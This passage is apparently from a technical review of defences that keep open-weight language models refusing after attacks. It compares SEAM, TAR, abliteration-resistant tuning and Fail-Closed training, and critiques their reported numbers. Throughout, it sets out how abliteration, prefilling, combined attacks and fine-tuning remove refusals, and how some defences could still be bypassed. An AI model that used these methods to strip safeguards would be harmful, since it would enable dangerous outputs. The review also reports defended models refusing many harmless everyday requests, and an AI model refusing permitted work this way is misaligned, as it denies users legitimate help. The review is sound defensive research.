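Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves, on a collection of human preference data from Anthropic. Their models were Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen and Gemma with 1 to 2 billion. They used harmful requests from BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a judge model fine-tuned for HarmBench. "Base" below means the ordinary chat model, which has had safety tuning but no extra safeguard. For Llama-3.1 8B, the main results table gives these ASRs (%):

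| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Base | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Base | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Base | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
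| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM makes the model safer when it isn't under attack and makes the simple prefill attack less effective. But it provides almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and HarmBench, and lowers the attack success rate by only 12 points on BeaverTails.

The abliteration columns use best-of-N scoring over up to 96 configurations, while the no-attack and prefilling-only results used only one. This exaggerates the difference between abliteration and prefilling. The scoring method can't explain away the SEAM result, though, because a single preselected configuration succeeded on 84% of the AdvBench requests.

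A separate study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, supports the same conclusion. It tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, a small model called SafeLM that learned safety during its original training, and Qwen3.5-9B. It reports that harmful replies increased substantially under two kinds of attack: removing refusal from the models' internal representations, and combining prefilling with a malicious system prompt.

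The size and family of the model made a large difference. On BeaverTails, adding a prefill to abliteration changed ASR (%) as follows:

| Model | Base | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 68 → 80 | 38 → 61 | 16 → 11 |
| Llama 3B | 59 → 89 | 41 → 80 | 22 → 13 |
| Llama 8B | 85 → 86 | 73 → 73 | 26 → 28 |
| Qwen, 1–2B | 70 → 68 | 16 → 63 | 26 → 30 |
| Gemma 1B | 93 → 96 | 80 → 76 | 76 → 66 |

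On the smaller Llama models, SEAM seems to give useful protection against abliteration until the attacker adds a prefill. Adding a prefill makes an even larger difference on Qwen, where abliteration alone broke only 16% of prompts. Prefilling alone broke 34% on Qwen, so Kuo and colleagues are wrong to describe abliteration as the stronger attack across all model families. Testing the SEAM version of Qwen against abliteration alone would make it look much safer than it is.

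Larger models were more vulnerable to abliteration under both safeguards. Part of this difference could be an artefact, since larger models have more layers and therefore more configurations to try (96 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 48 for the smallest). But the difference remained with 20 randomly chosen configurations per model. ASR on BeaverTails was then 28% for the smallest SEAM model and 39% for the largest, compared with 7% and 19% for TAR.

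In several cases, the prefill made abliteration less effective. On AdvBench, it lowered the ASR of the 8-billion-parameter TAR model from 62% to 43%. Kuo and colleagues don't explain why. Their prefill is the same for every request, so it might fit some badly and lead the model to give a vague answer that the judge rates as harmless. These drops don't help the defender much, because an attacker who notices them can leave out the prefill.

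### Why TAR looks stronger

On most of these figures, TAR resists abliteration much better than SEAM does. Kuo and colleagues suggest that simulating an attack during training suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly than SEAM's combination of losses. To support this, they compared how well the models separate harmful from harmless prompts internally. They abliterated each model, had it generate 128 tokens, and projected the last token's activations onto a two-dimensional plot. The two kinds of prompt were furthest apart in the TAR model, then SEAM, then the base model, and the models' resistance to abliteration followed the same order.

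Cause and effect could just as easily run the other way. After 128 tokens, the activations reflect what the model has written as well as what the user asked. Activations during a refusal are quite different from those during cooking advice, so a model that refuses more often will show a clearer separation whatever the cause of its refusals. Plotting the activations before the answer begins would have tested the explanation better. Kuo and colleagues made such a plot for the abliterated base model, and its harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separate, even though abliteration had worked on it. They also found that the model still refused several harmful prompts whose activations had moved in among the harmless ones during the answer.

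TAR also damaged the model, which may account for some of TAR's apparent strength. The TAR model scored 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the base model. Guessing gives 25, so TAR lost almost half of the base model's lead over guessing. The TAR model's answers to harmless instructions also overlapped less with reference answers, as measured by ROUGE-L. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9, compared with 31.6 for the base model and 31.3 for SEAM. On the smallest models, the score dropped from 29.0 to 22.9. A model that has lost this much ability will write fewer competent harmful answers, which lowers its ASR even when it doesn't refuse. Kuo and colleagues don't report how many of TAR's safe replies were real refusals.

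The damage may be partly due to how Kuo and colleagues trained the model. They made 750 updates with 4 to 16 steps of simulated fine-tuning each, while Tamirisa and colleagues made 100 updates with 64 steps each for their refusal version. The original recipe also reduced performance, as its MT-Bench score shows, but it may not produce the resistance or the MMLU loss that Kuo and colleagues measured.

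On HarmBench, the TAR model also answered 29% of the harmful requests with no attack at all, four times as many as the base model. This may be partly because TAR's loss rewards refusals only in the attacked copy, not in the untampered model. Tamirisa and colleagues rely on the safety tuning before TAR to make the untampered model refuse, and found this stage crucial.

### The figures that don't agree

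TAR's 33% on HarmBench under abliteration is much less reliable than it looks in the table. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kuo and colleagues report that ASR for the same model and requests is 30% with one random configuration, 52% with five and 77% with the full search over 96. The full search includes every set of five, so its best-of-N score can't be lower than 52%. The 33% therefore can't come from a full search on the same model with the same prompts and judge. The revised version of the paper contains both the 33% and the 77% and doesn't explain the difference.

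The 77% is consistent with the other figures in its table, but some of it may be due to chance. One random configuration did about as well as no attack, 30% against 29%, which suggests that many configurations have little effect on refusal. Each still changes the model slightly and so produces a somewhat different reply. Since the unedited model already answers 29% of these requests, 96 slightly different replies may include a harmful one by chance. Measuring how much of the 77% comes from removing refusal would require giving the unedited model 96 attempts as well, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

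Other results also disagree. TAR's ASR on AdvBench is 62% in one table and 68% in another. For the smallest Llama model with SEAM, abliteration's ASR on BeaverTails is 23%, 38% or 43%, depending on the table. Kuo and colleagues also compared safeguards using a different judge and another part of BeaverTails. In that comparison, abliteration succeeded on 83% of prompts with the 8-billion-parameter TAR model, compared with 26% in the main results. The different judge and prompts may explain the gap, but it is large enough to change the conclusion about TAR.

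*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance, and that data sets, metrics and attack configurations differ between studies. In this case, the figures vary widely even within a single paper.

The finding on SEAM is reliable for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the tables agree on the ASR for all three sets of requests (73%, 96% and 93%). For TAR, the results do show that abliteration raised ASR well above its unattacked level on BeaverTails and AdvBench, and that it worked nearly as well on Gemma, with an ASR of 76%, as it did on SEAM. TAR may make abliteration harder on some Llama and Qwen models, but these results can't show how much harder, and a developer who used it would have to accept a much weaker model.

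### Harmful behaviour that nobody has to teach

Both safeguards make it harder to train a model on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues describe the underlying weakness of earlier defences as the model's "trainability" on harmful data. This view fits naturally with fine-tuning experiments. An unprotected model refuses before it is trained on harmful examples and gives harmful answers afterwards, so the examples seem to have taught it to give them.

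Abliteration gave the base Llama model no harmful examples to learn from, yet the model still answered 97% of the AdvBench requests harmfully. Kuo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning attacks, too, often just remove refusals. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently a conference version of the same work, concludes that defences against harmful fine-tuning have not moved beyond shallow alignment.

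The assumption behind TAR and SEAM holds for some attackers. Someone who wants a model to do a harmful task it can't yet do has to teach it, and a safeguard against fine-tuning may hinder that. But the models already had the answers to the requests in these three collections, so an attacker only had to elicit them.

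## How does abliteration-resistant tuning work, and what does layering it achieve?

Abliteration gets past SEAM and, to a lesser extent, TAR, so Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, they abliterate a copy of the model, measure how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and change the original's weights to make those answers less likely. ART is a short extra round of training, so developers can apply it to an ordinary chat model or layer it on one that already has a safeguard. It made abliteration less effective on every model they tried, but the attack still worked on 49% to 78% of harmful prompts.

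### One step of training

ART trains on pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe. Its losses use cross-entropy (CE), the average of -log P over the tokens of an answer, where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A low CE on a harmful answer means that the model could easily have written it. One training step goes as follows:

1. They run the model on harmful and safe examples and calculate a difference in means at every layer.
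2. For each layer in turn, they make a copy of the model in which that layer can't write along its own direction. They then measure the copy's CE on the harmful answers.
3. They keep the copy with the largest fall in CE, because that is where abliteration did the most to bring out harmful answers.
4. In this copy, they calculate a loss that falls as harmful answers become less likely.
5. In the original model, they calculate an ordinary loss on the safe answers, called the retain loss.
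6. They add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original model.

For example, suppose the CE on harmful answers is 3.0 in the original model, and removing the direction lowers it to 2.8 at layer 5, 1.9 at layer 12 and 2.5 at layer 20. If no other layer gives a larger drop, ART trains against the edit at layer 12, where CE fell by 1.1.

In symbols, the two losses and the update are

L_ar = -log(CE of harmful answers in the abliterated copy + ε)

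L_ret = CE of safe answers in the original model

new weights = old weights - η × (γ₁ × gradient of L_ar + γ₂ × gradient of L_ret)

Here η is the step size and ε is a small constant. Kuo and colleagues set γ₁ to 1 and γ₂ to 2, so the retain loss has twice the weight.

ART takes more compute than ReFAT because it searches over layers, while ReFAT ablates a fixed block of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, so each search takes 32 runs over the harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues search only every ten steps and keep the chosen layer in between, so the search adds about three runs per step on average.

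The simulated attack is fairly mild because each copy loses only one direction at one layer, whereas full abliteration edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The test attack also edits one layer at a time, so it closely matches training, and the results don't show how ART performs against an edit to all layers at once.

The paper also leaves part of step 1 unclear, because it uses the same symbol for refusals of harmful prompts and for harmless prompts. If ART compares a harmful answer with a refusal of the same prompt, the activations are identical until the answers begin, so ART would have to estimate its direction from the answers. That direction might differ from the one the attack uses in the tests, which comes from the last token of the prompt. Brugere and colleagues report that ART has no public code, so readers can't check which version Kuo and colleagues used.

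### A gradient from the copy, applied to the original

ART takes the gradient of L_ar with respect to the abliterated copy's weights and applies it to the original's. An exact calculation would pass the gradient back through the ablation step, because the copy's weights depend on the original's. For a matrix W in the edited layer, with r held fixed and removed completely, this would give

exact gradient = G - r(rᵀG)

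where G is the gradient for the copy's version of the matrix. ART uses G as it is.

In the earlier example, r is (0.6, 0.8). If G is (1, 0) for one column of W, then rᵀG is 0.6 and r(rᵀG) is (0.36, 0.48), so the exact gradient is (0.64, -0.48). ART would apply (1, 0) instead. The difference, (0.36, 0.48), lies along r. It changes what the original model writes along the refusal direction, and abliterating the model again in the same way would erase that change.

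TAR uses a similar approximation, which assumes that the simulated attack would shift each weight by the same amount after an update as before it. In ART the approximation error is probably small, because the copy differs from the original in only one layer and, with r fixed, the gradients for all other weights need no correction.

An exact gradient would also account for how r changes with the weights. Because ART leaves this out, it rewards only changes that make harmful answers less likely once the current refusal direction is removed. It does not reward moving that direction to where an attacker's estimate would miss it.

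### What the logarithm does

As in SEAM, the logarithm weakens the push against harmful answers as they become less likely. It gives the gradient of CE a weight of 1/(CE + ε). Ignoring ε, the weights are:

| CE on harmful answers | Typical probability per token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.25 |

ART weights an update a quarter as heavily at a cross-entropy (CE) of 4 as at a CE of 1, so most of the training effect comes while the abliterated copy still gives harmful answers a high probability. The constant ε keeps the weight finite if CE approaches zero.

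The logarithm slows the increase in cross-entropy (CE) but never stops it, because a higher CE always means a lower loss. The retain loss and the small number of training steps therefore have to limit the damage.

SEAM's loss on safe answers has the same form as ART's. Dropping SEAM's cosine term, which pushes the harmful and harmless gradients in opposite directions, and measuring the harmful loss in an abliterated copy of the model essentially gives ART. On Google's Gemma 3 1B, abliteration succeeded on 80% of prompts with SEAM and 49% with ART, although SEAM had ten times as many training steps. This suggests that abliterating the copy helps, but the cosine term also differs between the two methods, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

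### Suppressing harmful answers without teaching refusal

ReFAT and DeepRefusal also ablate a direction during training, but they then train the model to write a refusal. ART works on the other side of the choice:

ReFAT: raise P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction ablated)

ART: lower P(harmful answer | harmful prompt, direction ablated)

Suppose an abliterated model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.8, a refusal with 0.1 and a vague reply with 0.1. If training lowers the harmful answer's probability to 0.2, the remaining 0.6 shifts to other responses. ReFAT's loss falls only if it shifts to the refusal, while ART's loss falls by the same amount whether it shifts to the refusal, the vague reply, nonsense or a harmful answer worded differently from the one in the training data. Brugere and colleagues later retested ART models and found many evasive replies.

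The retain loss applies only to the intact model, so it does not specify what the abliterated model should write. It is also unclear how many refusals the loss includes. Kuo and colleagues left out the alignment data that TAR and SEAM use because they found that it made models refuse more harmless requests.

Training on harmful answers has an advantage against prefilling, which starts the model's answer with harmful text. CE covers the whole answer, and the model predicts each token from the harmful tokens before it, so raising CE makes the model less likely to continue a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues also train on harmful openings, but they teach the model to switch to a refusal at that point. Because ART calculates CE in the abliterated copy, its training examples resemble the combined attack, in which the refusal direction has been removed and the harmful answer has already begun.

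### Results on a small model

Kuo and colleagues first applied ART to the ordinary chat version of Gemma 3 1B ("Base") and to versions with SEAM or TAR. They trained each model for 200 more steps with four examples per step, so each saw at most 800 examples. The layer search ran every ten steps, so each model trained against about 20 choices of layer. The training data were the Anthropic human preference data they had also used for SEAM and TAR. The test prompts came from BeaverTails.

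With no attack, ART lowered ASR from between 5% and 7% to 0% in all three versions. Under attack, the results were:

| Attack | Model | ASR without ART (%) | ASR with ART (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Base | 93 | 49 | 44 | 47% |
| Abliteration | SEAM | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Abliteration | TAR | 76 | 55 | 21 | 28% |
| Prefilling | Base | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
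| Prefilling | SEAM | 16 | 2 | 14 | 88% |
| Prefilling | TAR | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Combined | Base | 96 | 67 | 29 | 30% |
| Combined | SEAM | 76 | 68 | 8 | 11% |
| Combined | TAR | 66 | 56 | 10 | 15% |

The paper's abstract gives ART's reduction in ASR as "10%-20%" under abliteration, prefilling and their combination. This is a loose summary, since only four of the nine reductions are in that range in percentage points, and only three in relative terms. It greatly understates ART's effect on the base model under abliteration, where ASR fell by 44 points, and slightly overstates its effect on the SEAM model under the combined attack.

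An attacker with the weights can try both abliteration and the combined attack and use whichever works better. Without ART, the better attack succeeded on 96% of prompts with the base model, 80% with SEAM and 76% with TAR. Adding ART lowered these rates to 67%, 68% and 56%, drops of 29, 12 and 20 points. These drops describe ART's benefit better than the abliteration results alone, because they account for an attacker who can choose the stronger attack.

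Before ART, adding the prefill to abliteration lowered ASR by 4 points on the SEAM model and 10 points on the TAR model. After ART, it no longer lowered ASR on the base, SEAM or TAR model, and it raised ASR on the base model from 49% to 67%. ART alone thus looks much stronger against abliteration than against the combined attack, even though prefilling by itself succeeds only 5% of the time.

Kuo and colleagues again used best-of-N scoring, so one weak layer is enough for a prompt to count as broken. ART trains against only the weakest layer found in each search, which may leave others exposed. The paper doesn't report results for single configurations of ART models, so it's unclear whether ART made every layer somewhat safer or fixed a few layers completely.

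The attack estimates a new refusal direction on each trained model. Kuo and colleagues don't report testing a direction transferred from the original model, which can be the stronger attack.

### Does it help to have another safeguard underneath?

Adding ART to a safeguarded model helped under every attack in the table. But a developer who plans to use ART anyway needs to compare ART on the base model with ART on top of another safeguard.

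Under abliteration, ART did best without either safeguard, with an ASR of 49% on the base model, compared with 55% on TAR and 64% on SEAM. Under the combined attack, ART did best on TAR, with an ASR of 56%, compared with 67% on the base model and 68% on SEAM. Applying ART on top of TAR is therefore worthwhile if the attacker can use both methods, at least on this model. SEAM didn't help under the combined attack and raised ASR under abliteration by 15 points.

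ART's logarithm may be part of the reason. SEAM has already trained the model to give harmful answers a low probability, so their CE is probably high when ART begins. If it is still high after abliteration, ART's gradient gets a small weight and the model changes little in 200 steps. The paper reports no CE values, so nobody can check this explanation from the published results.

Layering here means training in sequence. ART's loss includes neither TAR's simulated fine-tuning nor SEAM's cosine term, so ART can weaken the earlier safeguard. A joint loss might preserve both safeguards better, but it would require more compute.

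The experiments also lack a control that trains the same model for 200 steps on the same safe answers without L_ar, which would isolate the effect of ablation. This control matters a great deal for Gemma. Yu and colleagues ran a similar one for ReFAT, and on the older Gemma 7B, extra refusal training alone lowered ASR under ablation about as much as ART did here. Some of ART's improvement could therefore come from further training of any kind on safe answers, though the models, data and attacks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that ART's ablation is useless.

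Small differences between the models could also be due to chance. In their survey of earlier evaluations, Brugere and colleagues record no repeated training runs with different random seeds for ART. Without repeated runs, the difference between 67% and 68% means very little, and even the six-point difference between ART alone and ART on TAR is hard to interpret. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, another safeguard against fine-tuning attacks, and found that small changes in the test setup could make them much less effective than their original papers had reported, which is a reason to be cautious about single results.

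### Abliteration and fine-tuning on a larger model

A second experiment used Llama-3.1 8B and trained with ART for 1,000 steps. Its purpose was to see whether layering could protect against both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested each attack separately, with these ASRs (%):

| Model | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.6 | 99 | 99 |
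| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 | 83 |
| ART alone | 76.8 | 65 | 76.8 |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6 | 78 | 78 |
| TAR + ART | 43.0 | 67 | 67 |

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) alone cut the attack success rate under abliteration by 34 points but did not change it under fine-tuning. This is expected given ART's loss, which lowers the probability of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers directly raises that probability again, and ART's training does not simulate that attack.

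Combining TAR and ART gave the most balanced protection, keeping TAR's resistance to fine-tuning and gaining nearly all of ART's resistance to abliteration. If attackers can choose between fine-tuning and abliteration, the highest ASR they can reach is 67% against TAR + ART, compared with 83% against TAR alone and 76.8% against ART alone. This is the paper's strongest evidence for layering. SEAM again contributed little, and SEAM + ART did worse under abliteration than ART alone.

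ASR under fine-tuning fell from 50.4% with TAR alone to 43.0% with TAR and ART together, and the reason for this is less clear. ART did not lower it on the base model or on SEAM. The two methods may reinforce each other, but the 7-point drop could also be chance, since it appears to come from a single training run.

The fine-tuning attack used 100 harmful examples and 900 from an ordinary task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The experiment tested only this one fixed attack, whereas the original TAR paper tested its refusal version against five. The result therefore shows that TAR's protection can survive a round of ART, but not how much an attacker would gain by trying other data or training settings. The experiment also didn't test an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then abliterates it.

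The other fine-tuning safeguards in the comparison didn't stop abliteration either. ASR was 87% with RepNoise and 79% with Vaccine, which trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its internal activations. ART alone resisted abliteration better than either, but Vaccine was much better than ART against the fine-tuning attack, with an ASR of 56.8%.

These figures are not comparable with those for Gemma, because Kuo and colleagues switched to BeaverDam-7B, a judge model released with BeaverTails, for the Llama experiment and used a separate part of that collection. This is the experiment in which TAR's ASR under abliteration was much higher than in their main results. Comparisons within the Llama table are sound in principle, because all six models were tested with the same prompts and judge. But comparing the two tables can't establish whether ART works better on large or small models.

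The larger model with ART was not tested against prefilling or the combined attack, so the combined result comes only from versions of a single model with one billion parameters.

### The cost to ordinary use

Kuo and colleagues measured ART's side effects on Gemma with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They counted refusals and measured ROUGE-L:

| Measure | Base | SEAM | TAR |
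|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused without ART (%) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Harmless requests refused with ART (%) | 11.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| ROUGE-L without ART | 25.8 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| ROUGE-L with ART | 24.9 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

The paper calls this a "modest utility cost", which seems generous for the base model. A chat model that refused none of these requests now refuses about one in nine, and these are everyday instructions, not requests written to look dangerous. ART's loss doesn't directly penalize helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the new refusals suggest the training generalized too broadly.

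Adding ART to TAR had the opposite effect and cut refusals of harmless requests by more than half. The extra training may have undone some of TAR's excessive caution. ART also lowered ASR under every attack, so it didn't simply make the model more compliant. Of the three ART models, TAR + ART refused the fewest harmless requests and was the safest under the combined attack.

The refusal count could miss some of ART's side effects. It detects refusals by stock phrases, so it counts a reply that merely avoids the question as an answer. The test should look for such evasion because ART's loss rewards any alternative to the harmful answer.

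ROUGE-L is also a weak measure of quality because it scores how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Here the TAR model scored higher than the base model despite refusing 13.5% of the requests. In another of the paper's tests, abliteration raised the base Llama's ROUGE-L from 31.6 to 34.5 while lowering its MMLU score from 68.0 to 67.0. The small changes in ROUGE-L after ART are therefore weak evidence of whether the model lost knowledge or reasoning ability. Kuo and colleagues report no MMLU scores for ART models, and no utility results for the Llama models trained with ART.

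They describe the setup as deliberately lightweight and suggest that more data and more frequent abliteration during training could improve it. That may be right, but more training could also add refusals or damage the model's other abilities. Without results for different numbers of training steps, we cannot tell how much protection ART could provide while keeping these side effects acceptable to developers.

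### Other evidence on the combined attack

So far, only Kuo and colleagues appear to have reported results for abliteration followed by prefilling on the same model. The ReFAT paper did not test prefilling. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening while its refusal direction is ablated, which is close to the combined attack, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* gives separate results for the two attacks. Brugere and colleagues also score them separately in their larger comparison. A model that resists each attack alone could still fail when the two are combined.

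A defence that works against prefilling alone can still fail when prefilling is combined with another attack. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a defence that uses the prompt instead of changing the weights. The prompt shows the model examples of answers that turn from apparent agreement to refusal. On Llama-3.1 8B, prefilling alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% according to a judge model, but combining it with each of three known jailbreak prompts raised ASR to between 30% and 59%. The paper didn't test abliteration, so these numbers don't carry over to ART.

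*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that a prefilled model represents a request as harmful just as strongly as when it refuses. The prefill acts mainly through attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied words. Putting the internal state of a refusing model back into the attacked one raised refusals to 74%. Prefilling thus seems to keep the model's recognition of harm from affecting its answer, whereas abliteration removes part of the internal signal for refusal. A model can resist one of these changes and still be vulnerable when both happen at once.

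*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) compares prefilled models with abliterated ones but doesn't combine the two attacks. For gpt-oss-120b, evaluators preferred the prefilled model's harmful answers to those of an uncensored version in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next models, the abliterated versions often gave more detail than the prefilled ones. Which attack is more useful therefore depends on the model, and attack success rate alone doesn't capture the difference.

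In the same study, a prefill designed for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next reached an ASR of 54.8% on that model, 22.4 points above the best general-purpose prefill. General-purpose prefills also lowered scores on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 points, while a model-specific one lowered them by only 4.8. A poorly fitting prefill can evidently make a model's answers worse, which may be why prefilling sometimes weakened abliteration in Kuo and colleagues' tests. They used one fixed opening for every request and every model, so ART's ASRs of 1% to 5% under prefilling and 56% to 68% under the combined attack could well be higher with a prefill chosen to suit the model.

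## Does it help to spread refusal over several directions or many words?

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all train a model against the removal of one estimated refusal direction at any given point in the network. This training can succeed by shifting refusal to another direction, which an attacker can then look for. Two other defences are meant to keep the model refusing after any single direction is removed. Fail-Closed Alignment trains a model to refuse while every direction on a growing list is removed. Extended-refusal tuning changes the wording of refusals so that the model explains the topic before declining.

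### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong take their method's name from engineering, where a lock fails open if it unlocks when the power goes out and fails closed if it stays locked. They call ordinary chat models fail-open because removing one direction stops most refusals, even if other directions also affect refusal. They want a model in which any one of several directions can produce a refusal on its own.

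Training has ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. They search the current model for a direction that causes refusals when added and prevents them when removed. The search starts from a difference in means and improves it with gradients, a method called Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO).
2. They add the direction to the list from earlier rounds.
3. They train the model to refuse harmful prompts with every direction on the list removed, at all layers and token positions.

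In round k, the loss is

L = -log P(refusal | harmful prompt, r₁ to rₖ ablated) + λ × KL(original model ‖ trained model, on harmless prompts)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They remove nothing on harmless prompts, so this term keeps the intact model's ordinary behaviour close to the original's. They set λ to 1.

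The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 from XSTest. In nearly all cases, the original model writes its own refusals and helpful answers, so training doesn't also have to teach it another model's style. When trained on ready-made answers instead, Gemma2-2B had a higher ASR and refused more harmless requests.

### Why the directions have to go together

Directions from different rounds are not necessarily at right angles, so removing only the newest one can leave part of an older one in place. Suppose the first two rounds found r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation is h = (2, 1, 3). The dot product h·r₂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so removing r₂ alone gives

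(2, 1, 3) - 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 3)

The result still has a component of 0.8 along r₁, which the model could still use to refuse. Removing r₁ and then r₂ doesn't work either. The first step gives (0, 1, 3) and the second gives (-0.48, 0.36, 3), which puts a component of -0.48 back along r₁.

Coalson and Hong therefore remove the directions' whole span, meaning every vector that one can build by adding multiples of them. They find vectors of length 1 that cover the same span and are at right angles to each other, and make these the columns of a matrix Q. Then they calculate

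h' = h - QQᵀh

In the example, the columns of Q are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting QQᵀh = (2, 1, 0) from h leaves h' = (0, 0, 3), which has no component along r₁, r₂ or any combination of them. Removing ten directions takes away ten of Llama3-8B's 4,096 dimensions.

### The test with all ten directions removed

Coalson and Hong tested the finished Llama3-8B on 200 harmful prompts while removing the refusal directions used in training. Removing all ten raised its ASR only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a variant with just the newest direction removed in each round. When they removed all ten of that variant's own directions, its ASR reached 97%.

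When the researchers added the variant's ten directions one at a time on harmless prompts, five of them lowered the share of requests answered to below 80%. The full method also had five such directions. A model can therefore have several directions that each cause refusals and still stop refusing once all of them are removed.

But by the tenth round, Coalson and Hong had trained the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed, so the test repeats a training condition on new prompts. The variant was never trained under that condition, which makes some of the gap between 1% and 97% unsurprising. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new direction. If the model still refuses with all ten removed, something outside them must be producing the refusals, and an attacker would search for it.

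A model can also keep refusing after losing ten directions without special training. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), a Llama model without any such defence still refused 66% of the time after losing ten leading directions in a narrow band of layers. It refused 10% of the time after losing twenty, and never after losing at least twenty over a wider band. Coalson and Hong's test is harsher because it covers every layer, but the result still depends on which ten directions the testers choose.

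### A newly calculated direction

An appendix to the Fail-Closed paper comes closer to a real attack. It calculates one refusal direction as a difference in means and another with RDO, and removes each separately. These are the ASRs (%), with the difference in means first and RDO second:

| Model | Original | Perturbed embeddings | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
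| Llama3-8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fail-Closed has an average ASR of 2.5%, compared with 5.5% for training on perturbed embeddings and 11.8% for DeepRefusal. An attacker would use whichever direction works better on each model, which raises the averages to 5.0%, 10.8% and 17.8%, respectively.

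Llama3-8B refused almost as often after all ten training directions were removed, but removing a single direction found with RDO broke its refusal on 17% of prompts. The paper does not say outright whether the researchers calculated the RDO directions on each defended model or on the original. The 17% result suggests that they used the defended model, because the original's direction should resemble r₁, and removing r₁ had almost no effect. If so, removing one direction calculated after the defense training did far more damage than removing all ten directions used in that training.

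Training on perturbed embeddings, which involves no ablation, did about as well as Fail-Closed on every model except Gemma2-9B. But the Llama3-8B model trained this way answered only 18% of 50 harmless XSTest requests, while the Fail-Closed version answered 92%.

Coalson and Hong's figures also disagree with earlier ones. The DeepRefusal paper reports an ASR of 0.2% for its defense on Llama-3 8B when the attack uses a newly estimated difference in means, but Coalson and Hong measured 16.0%. For training on harmful openings without ablation, the DeepRefusal paper reports 77.7%, and Coalson and Hong measured 2.0%. The two teams used different training runs, prompts and judges, which may explain the gaps.

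### Prefilling

Fail-Closed training includes no harmful openings, but it still helped against prefilling. Coalson and Hong tested this by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. The training lowered the average attack success rate across five models and all prefill lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%.

Most of the remaining attack success comes from Llama3-8B, where the attack success rate (ASR) was between 83.5% and 87.5%. ASR stayed at or below 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Without Llama3-8B, the average would be about 6%. Xie and colleagues got much the same result on Llama3-8B when they trained it with ablation but no harmful openings.

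Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need explicit training against prefilling. They did not test ablation and prefilling together, and the results on Llama3-8B (17% and 87.5%) give little reason to expect it to resist the combined attack.

### Prompt attacks and harmless requests

In the paper's main result, which covers six prompt-based jailbreaks and five models, Fail-Closed had an average ASR of 1.6%, compared with 3.25% for DeepRefusal and 2.1% for LAT. The difference from DeepRefusal is statistically reliable, but the difference from LAT could be due to chance. The one large exception was an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request, which still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B.

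The method's advantage is clearer on harmless requests. Fail-Closed models answered 88.5% of them on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the rival defences. On Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent IBM model, DeepRefusal had a lower jailbreak ASR than Fail-Closed (0.7% against 1.9%), but it answered only 38% of the XSTest requests, while Fail-Closed answered all of them.

One likely reason is how each method treats harmless prompts in training. DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction on these prompts too, while Fail-Closed leaves the model intact and penalizes changes from its original answers. That may be why Coalson and Hong could remove directions everywhere on harmful prompts without the steep rise in over-refusal that DeepRefusal showed at its strongest setting.

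### Are there really ten directions?

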